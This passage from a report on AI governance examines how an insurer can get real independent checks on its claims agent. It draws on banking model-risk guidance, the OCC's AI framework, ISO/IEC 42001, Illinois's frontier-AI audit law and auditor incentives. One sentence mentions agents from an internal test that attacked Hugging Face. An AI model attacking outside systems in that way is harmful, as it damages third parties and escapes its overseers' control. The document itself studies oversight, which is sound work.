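US banking regulators included the idea of "effective challenge" in their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of harm from decisions based on quantitative models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced that guidance but kept the idea. Effective challenge means that experts analyse a model critically and bring about any necessary changes. They need enough expertise to find the model's faults, enough independence to stay objective, and enough influence in the organisation to get it changed.

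A reviewer can easily lack the expertise, independence or influence that effective challenge requires. The engineer who built the claims agent has the expertise but wants to see it in use. A consultant may be expert and independent, but the head of claims can ignore their report. The auditor can test for effective challenge by looking for changes that resulted from objections. If reviewers raised 30 objections in a year and nobody changed an agent or a limit as a result, the insurer is paying for criticism that has no effect. If some objections were wrong, the record should explain why the insurer rejected them.

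The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC jointly issued the new guidance on 17 April 2026. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not cover generative or agentic AI, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing. The guidance isn't enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may still act if poor management of a model breaks the law or is unsafe. The guidance keeps internal audit separate from the people who validate models. Auditors generally evaluate whether the validation is rigorous and effective, and do not repeat it.

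The OCC bulletin that announced the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), said the agencies planned to ask "in the near future" for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes an FDIC request that mentions agentic AI but concerns IT examinations in general.

On 4 November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) introduced a framework that does cover agents. The title is the US government's new term for AI. The OCC wrote the framework for its examiners and organized it into six "pillars". The assurance pillar concerns evidence that controls continue to work, and includes testing, records, outside suppliers, internal audit and independent challenge. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds that banks should consider keeping records good enough to reconstruct an agent's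 significant actions.

The framework applies to national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks. It creates no new requirements, and National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. The insurer is outside its scope but can borrow from it. According to Steptoe, one consideration is whether the people who oversee a high-consequence system have the information, authority and practical ability to intervene. The insurer's stop drill would test this better than an interview would.

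### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews that organisations use to manage their AI. Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can adopt it, so the insurer could seek certification. An outside body would then check whether the insurer had the required processes and followed them, and would repeat the check periodically.

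The certificate is reasonable evidence that someone has assigned responsibilities, assessed risks and set up reviews. It does not show that the claims agent is safe or that the payment system blocks a transfer of £600, because the certifier assesses the management system, not individual agents. An insurer that followed its own procedure perfectly could still have set its payment ceiling too high.

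A certificate also covers only a stated scope. A supplier might hold a certificate for its main product while the insurer buys a different product. Before relying on the certificate, the insurer should read its scope and ask for recent test results for the agent it plans to use.

### Outside checks on AI developers

Illinois has passed a law that requires outside audits of some AI developers, but not of an insurer that rents a model. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and that its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

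Illinois's frontier AI law sets detailed requirements for the auditor's competence and for conflicts of interest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315* (2026), says developers must also publish a safety framework that addresses the risks of using their models internally. The requirement to cover internal use matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an internal test.

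Law firms differ on what the audit covers. Skadden says it checks whether the developer complies with the law and has adequate internal controls for doing so, while Crowell & Moring say it examines the model's risks and the measures against them. An auditor who checks only compliance might pass a developer that keeps every promise in a weak framework, whereas one who examines the risks could also ask whether those promises are sufficient.

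In July 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine noted that neither California nor New York required independent audits. California's registry of AI auditors can help a firm find an auditor, but it does not by itself oblige the firm to hire one.

Other outside checks are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It covers only the companies that signed, and no court can enforce it. The same month, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

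Embedded evaluators could watch work in progress, while an annual auditor usually sees only records of it. In the pilot review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found new vulnerabilities, which suggests that outsiders with good access can find faults a company has missed. But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can restrict what they see or end the arrangement.

None of these checks applies to an ordinary firm just because it uses agents. If a large developer supplies the insurer's model, an audit might find a fault in the model, but the auditor would have no reason to check whether the insurer's own payment limits work.

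### What an auditor paid by the firm can miss

A ban on financial interests does not remove the auditor's interest in being hired again. Suppose an auditor earns £150,000 a year from the insurer, expects five more years of work, and is 20 percentage points more likely to lose the contract after a critical report. Such a report would cost the auditor £150,000 on average. The auditor might not lie, but could describe a serious fault as an "opportunity for improvement".

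The firm also influences what the auditor sees. If the insurer supplies the list of agents, the auditor will probably miss the unapproved ones. If it chooses the week of the visit, staff can clear the unread alerts beforehand. An auditor who checks written procedures may never learn that the head of claims phones the department before each decision. In a footnote, Schuett mentions a concern from research on external audits that being seen to have an audit can matter more to an organisation's legitimacy than its findings.

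The insurer can reduce these problems through the contract. The board's audit committee, not the monitoring department or the claims division, should choose the auditor and agree the scope. A single five-year term without renewal would remove the hope of another contract, as long as the insurer could not end the term early because of a critical report. The auditor should draw the samples, choose the dates of the drills and send the full report to the committee before any manager can edit it. Managers should be able to attach a written reply in case the auditor has made a mistake.

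Even then, the auditor may look mainly for faults that cost the insurer money, and wrongly refusing a claim does not. The contract should therefore require the auditor to reopen a random sample of refused claims and have an independent claims specialist decide them again without seeing the agent's decision.
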